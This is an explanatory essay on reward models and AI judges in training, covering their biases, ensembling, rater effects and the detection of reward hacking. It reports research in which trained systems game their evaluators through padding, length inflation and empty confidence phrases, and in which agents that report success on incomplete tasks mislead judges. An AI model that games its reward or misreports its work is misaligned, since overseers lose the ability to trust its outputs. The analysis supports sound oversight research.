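Testing an evaluator on answers pooled across prompts can overstate how well it chooses among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to one prompt. Picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved, partly because the judge gave two answers the same score in 67% of comparisons.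 In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the figure from 21% to 61%.

### When one model's scale is wider

Suppose one reward model scores answer A 1 unit above answer B, and another, whose scale is four times as wide, scores B 2 units above A. The mean of the raw scores is half a unit higher for B, since (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. If we first divide the second model's scores by four, its gap shrinks to 0.5, and the mean is higher for A by (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

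The raw mean would be better than rescaling if the second model's score differences accurately reflected how often people choose each answer, because its stronger preference should then count for more.

In practice, we often can't read reward scores literally as log-odds. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, measured how much five leading reward models' scores differed between sentences with male and female pronouns. The average difference per occupation was 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B and about 27 for Eurus-RM-7B. As log-odds, 27 would mean that people prefer one pronoun by more than 500 billion to one. If we averaged the two models' raw scores, ArmoRM would have almost no influence on the result.

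The usual solution is to standardise each model's scores before adding them. *GDPO* (2026) proposes doing this within each group of answers to the same prompt:

standardised score = (score − the model's average for the group) / the model's standard deviation for the group

*Decomposer* (2026) explains that if the training method adds the rewards first and standardises only the total, the reward with the highest variance can dominate. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports training image generators with two rewards, one that predicted which images people prefer and one that checked whether an image matched its description. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, but standardising them separately and then adding them improved both. These two rewards measured different qualities, but the same arithmetic applies to several reward models that measure one quality.

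Standardising within a group can also amplify noise. If a reward model gives eight answers almost identical scores, dividing by their tiny standard deviation exaggerates trivial differences. The division also biases training according to how difficult each question is, which is why Rentschler and Roberts (2026) leave it out of their version of GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. One compromise would be to estimate each reward model's standard deviation over many prompts and use that fixed value for every group.

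There appears to be little or no published work that fits rater models to reward models' scores. The many-facet Rasch model, which Cong and colleagues and Sachdeva and Boudol applied to AI judges, wouldn't transfer directly to most reward models, because their scores are continuous and have no categories or thresholds. A simple adaptation would be:

score = model's constant for this prompt + model's spread × quality + error

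Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt removes the constant, so a model of this kind could estimate differences in spread but not severity. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a similar equation after putting all the evaluators on a common scale. They prove that scores alone can't identify an error that all the evaluators share. The same limit applies to panels of AI judges.

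### Pass or fail verdicts bring severity back

Some evaluators used in training return a verdict instead of a score. A verdict depends on a threshold, so some evaluators are again stricter or more lenient than others. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models that can read text and images. Each model examined records of AI agents using a computer or phone and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people labelled each of the 1,019 records, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The agents had succeeded in 43% of the records. Here are the results for seven of the models.

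| Model | Successes accepted | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally accurate, at 84.5% and 83.3%, but made opposite mistakes. Haiku rejected 19% of the successes, while Gemini accepted 26% of the failures.

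Most of the models were also too lenient when compared with the human labels. Together, they wrongly accepted three failures for every success they wrongly rejected. Every model's most common error was accepting an incomplete task. The models seemed to rely heavily on the agent's account of its work. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the models were given changed only 5% to 7%. An agent that confidently reports success can therefore mislead many of them at once.

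A majority vote of the three best models was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best model alone. For about 99% of the records, at least one model in the pool was right, but a majority vote doesn't identify which one.

Severity can also determine whether a system learns anything from a prompt. If a lenient verdict model passes all eight of a system's answers, GRPO subtracts the average of 1 from each score of 1, which leaves zeros, and the system learns nothing from that prompt. A very strict model that fails all eight has the same effect. Continuous scores avoid this problem because answers on the same side of the pass mark can still receive different scores.

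### Feature biases in reward models

Reward models, like AI judges, can favour long or well-formatted answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how four reward models and three AI judges responded to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to strengthen that feature, then rewrite the results to weaken it again. Both answers in each pair therefore came from the rewriting model, so traces of rewriting are less likely to explain a preference. Three people also compared each pair.

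The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists was less worrying than the preference for length because people mostly shared it. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, but on more than 50% of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while reward models chose it about as often as people did.

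Disagreement on individual pairs is an imperfect measure of bias, because two unbiased evaluators choosing at random would disagree half the time. The gap between how often models and people prefer the altered version is more informative, and it averaged 20.5 percentage points. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the altered version was labelled as worse. This cut the gap to 10.0 points without lowering performance on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, but disagreement fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

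Some of these preferences probably come from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers in that data used lists, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can turn this mild tendency into a strong one. If two answers were otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry model would represent a 65.5% preference as a score difference of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, so the answer with lists would always score higher. A system that always picks the highest score would then never choose the answer without lists, although people would choose it about a third of the time.

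A good benchmark result doesn't rule out social bias either. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and similar systems, 24 of which had RewardBench scores. Models with higher scores tended to judge safety and ethics more accurately (rank correlation 0.80). They also tended to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37, which could be chance). The positive correlations came mostly from differences between model families, so improving a particular model's benchmark score might not reduce its stereotypes.

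Averages can hide such biases. Skywork-8B, a leading reward model, chose the stereotypical sentence 64% of the time for gender and 40% of the time for religion, but its overall rate was 51%, which looks almost neutral.

An ensemble of reward models may reduce some biases and preserve others. On a test with male and female pronouns, Skywork-8B preferred the male version 73% of the time, while Eurus-RM-7B preferred the female version 65% of the time, so averaging their rescaled scores might partly cancel these preferences. On the stereotype test, however, 12 of 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none significantly preferred the opposite. Averaging those models would preserve the preference. The pronoun results are fragile, since adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9% to 32% of the models' choices.

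### The people behind the training data

Reward models learn from human raters, who have their own habits. When these raters score answers instead of choosing between two, their severity and their use of the scale matter.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for these differences after training the reward model. The data came from 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each person, Raj fitted a straight line:

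person's score = slope × reward model's score + offset + error

The offset resembles leniency, and the slope shows how widely the person spreads their scores. Many people had rated only a few answers, so their own estimates were unreliable. Raj therefore pulled each estimate toward the group average, giving the person's own estimate a weight of:

weight = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance of this person's estimate)

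If the variance of slopes between people is 1 and the error variance of one person's estimate is 3, that estimate gets a weight of 0.25 and the group average gets 0.75. The less data a person has, the more their estimate moves toward the group average.

Using the same line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points when predicting new scores. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and pulling those lines toward the average reduced it to 23.3. Much of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting them still helped in a control test where the reward scores were shuffled and so contained no information about the answers. The method therefore captures how generously people score more than how they respond to quality. Its benefit also depends on the reward model. With one kind of reward, it made predictions worse for two of three models from the Llama family.

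The correction can't change which of two answers a reward model scores higher, because a straight line with a positive slope preserves their order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% both with and without the personal adjustments. The correction can still affect training methods that use the size of a score difference, but it won't remove a bias the people shared.

Human raters may also drift as they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a person's state while annotating distort their choices, and that reward models pass the distortion on to the systems they train. The paper offers a framework for auditing this effect, but its size is still unknown.

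### Why training changes the problem

As shown earlier, the mean score of a panel of J judges has error variance S + V/J, where S comes from the error the judges share and V from each judge's own error. That describes the error on a typical answer. When a system writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the error on that answer matters more. This error is usually positive, because an answer can win by being good or by being overrated by the ensemble.

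Suppose a system writes 100 answers whose quality has a variance of 1. Each reward model's error also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality, and both quality and error follow bell curves. The table shows the average result of choosing the answer with the highest mean score.

| Ensemble | Error variance of the mean | True quality of the chosen answer | Overestimate of its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
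| 1 model | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10 models, error correlation 0.4 | 0.46 | 2.08 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited models, error correlation 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.12 | 0.85 |
| 10 models, independent errors | 0.10 | 2.39 | 0.24 |

A perfect evaluator would choose an answer with a quality of 2.51. The ten correlated models nearly halve the overestimate, but adding any number of similar models barely reduces it further. With an unlimited number of these models, the overestimate grows from 0.85 to 1.30 if the system generates 10,000 answers instead of 100.

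Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this growth. If v is the error variance of the ensemble's mean and extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve, then searching K answers produces an average overestimate of at most √(2v × log K), apart from any error that is constant for the prompt. The limit grows slowly with K but shrinks toward zero only if v does.

In my example, quality keeps improving as the search widens because quality has no ceiling and extreme errors are no easier to find than extreme quality. Neither condition has to hold in training. Once a system answers nearly every mathematics question correctly, its accuracy can hardly improve, but it can still learn wording that makes evaluators more confident. Training also changes which answers the system writes next, rather than only choosing among existing ones.

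This is how a system ends up reward hacking, or earning higher scores without getting better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking with a similar decomposition, in which the judge's score is the true reward plus bias and noise. Hacking occurs when the average bias grows during training. A large bias is therefore harmless if it applies equally to every answer, but a small bias can matter if the system can easily increase it.

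### What happens to ensembles under pressure

Eisenstein and colleagues trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, and turned each version into five reward models. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when they were used to choose the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different versions of T5 picked different answers more than half the time on two of the tasks. Disagreement grew as training moved the system's answers away from the kind the reward models had learned from.

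Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single models, and ensembles built from different versions of T5 did better than those built from one version. Ensembles still failed when all their members made the same mistake. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chatbots overused formulaic answer formats.

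A recent theorem explains why adding more reward models can't fix such failures. Many training methods maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original system. The strength of this penalty is λ. If training works perfectly, the probability of each answer becomes:

new probability is proportional to original probability × e^(reward / λ)

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study ensembles of reward models drawn independently from the same training process. They prove that as the ensemble grows, the trained system's true performance approaches that of a system trained on the process's average reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. The ensemble therefore becomes as good as a perfect reward model if the average reward is correct, but if the average is biased, adding models only brings the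 system closer to the result of training on that biased reward.

For example, suppose that before training, a system gives a concise answer 90% of the time and a padded one 10% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the concise answer and 0 for the padded one, but every reward model adds 1.5 to the padded answer's score. The table shows how often the trained system would give the padded answer.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | With the true reward | With an unlimited biased ensemble |
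|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 58% |
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | 94% |

A strong penalty limits the damage from the bias by keeping the system close to its original behaviour. As the penalty weakens, the odds of the padded answer grow exponentially. The theorem describes ideal training, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test its predictions about ensembles. The theorem also covers only reward models from one training process, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from adding evaluators with different biases.

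Rentschler and Roberts tested a more varied ensemble. They trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics questions without using the correct answers. They showed each solution to an evaluator model, asked it "Is the answer correct?", and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, but as training continued it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became repetitive and used empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

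Replacing the single evaluator with four models from different families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The system learned patterns that most of the evaluators scored highly, even though averaging logarithms sharply lowers the reward when one evaluator gives an answer almost no chance of being correct. All four evaluators were fairly small, and one was the model in training, so a stronger ensemble might have delayed the collapse.

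Rentschler and Roberts found that showing the evaluator a few correct answers helped more. Accuracy stayed stable with correct answers for 10% of the questions and declined only slightly with 1%.

### Can disagreement protect an ensemble?

If reward models disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong, so it seems sensible to distrust their average score. Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracting the standard deviation of the models' scores from their mean. This guards against errors that only some of the models make, but if all of them overrate an answer equally, the standard deviation is zero and the answer keeps its inflated score.

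In *Judging the Judges* (a third paper with that title), Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to decide which answers a system should learn from. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with AI judges scoring its answers against rubrics. The table shows the results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
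| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Mean of Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 |
| The same mean, ignoring answers with strong disagreement | 0.347 |

The plain mean was worse than the better judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers with the largest disagreements between judges raised the score above both. The best result, 0.364, came from pairing DeepSeek with GPT-4o mini, giving more weight to the more confident judge and again ignoring answers with strong disagreement. GPT-4o mini also graded the benchmark, but this combination still came first when a model from another family regraded the answers.

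The benefit may be less reliable than it appears from these scores. In a test on part of HealthBench, ignoring 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring 2% lowered it to 0.273 and ignoring 9% to 0.301. Differences between training runs could easily produce such an uneven pattern, and the published margins of error for HealthBench don't cover those differences. On a science benchmark with five runs for each method, the advantage over the best single judge was too small to distinguish from chance.

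In the same experiments, training exposed differences between judges' length preferences. On part of HealthBench, 4% of the untrained system's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with gpt-oss-120b, even though all the judges used the same rubrics. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o mini run cut its share to 0.2% and slightly improved its score, which means much of the extra length was unnecessary.

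Afrin and Shihab's results also suggest that the rule for combining scores matters less than finding better evidence. They had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions and used five evaluators to choose the best. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions, compared with 7.5% for the best single evaluator. CARE, which models shared errors, reached 9.2%, and taking the minimum score reached 10.8%. No difference from the plain mean was clearly more than chance. A perfect evaluator would have reached 36.7%, so even the best rule missed most of the available improvement.

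### Detecting reward hacking during training

Developers can check for reward hacking by having a second evaluator score the same answers and keeping its scores out of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes running this check every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second evaluator's fall or level off, the system is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant difference in severity between the two doesn't affect the check, because it depends on how the gap between their scores changes.

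*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the second evaluator, and counts a criterion as satisfied only if all three agree. This makes it harder for overly high scores from one judge to hide a problem. But if training increases a feature that the training judge and all three panel members overrate, both sets of scores can rise.

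The second evaluator's own errors can also be misleading. If it randomly underrates an answer, every training evaluator will appear to overrate that answer, which looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two reference evaluators with independent errors can correct for this, because random mistakes in one won't match those in the other. But such evaluators are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics questions but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which had no answer key to show which evaluator was closer to the truth.
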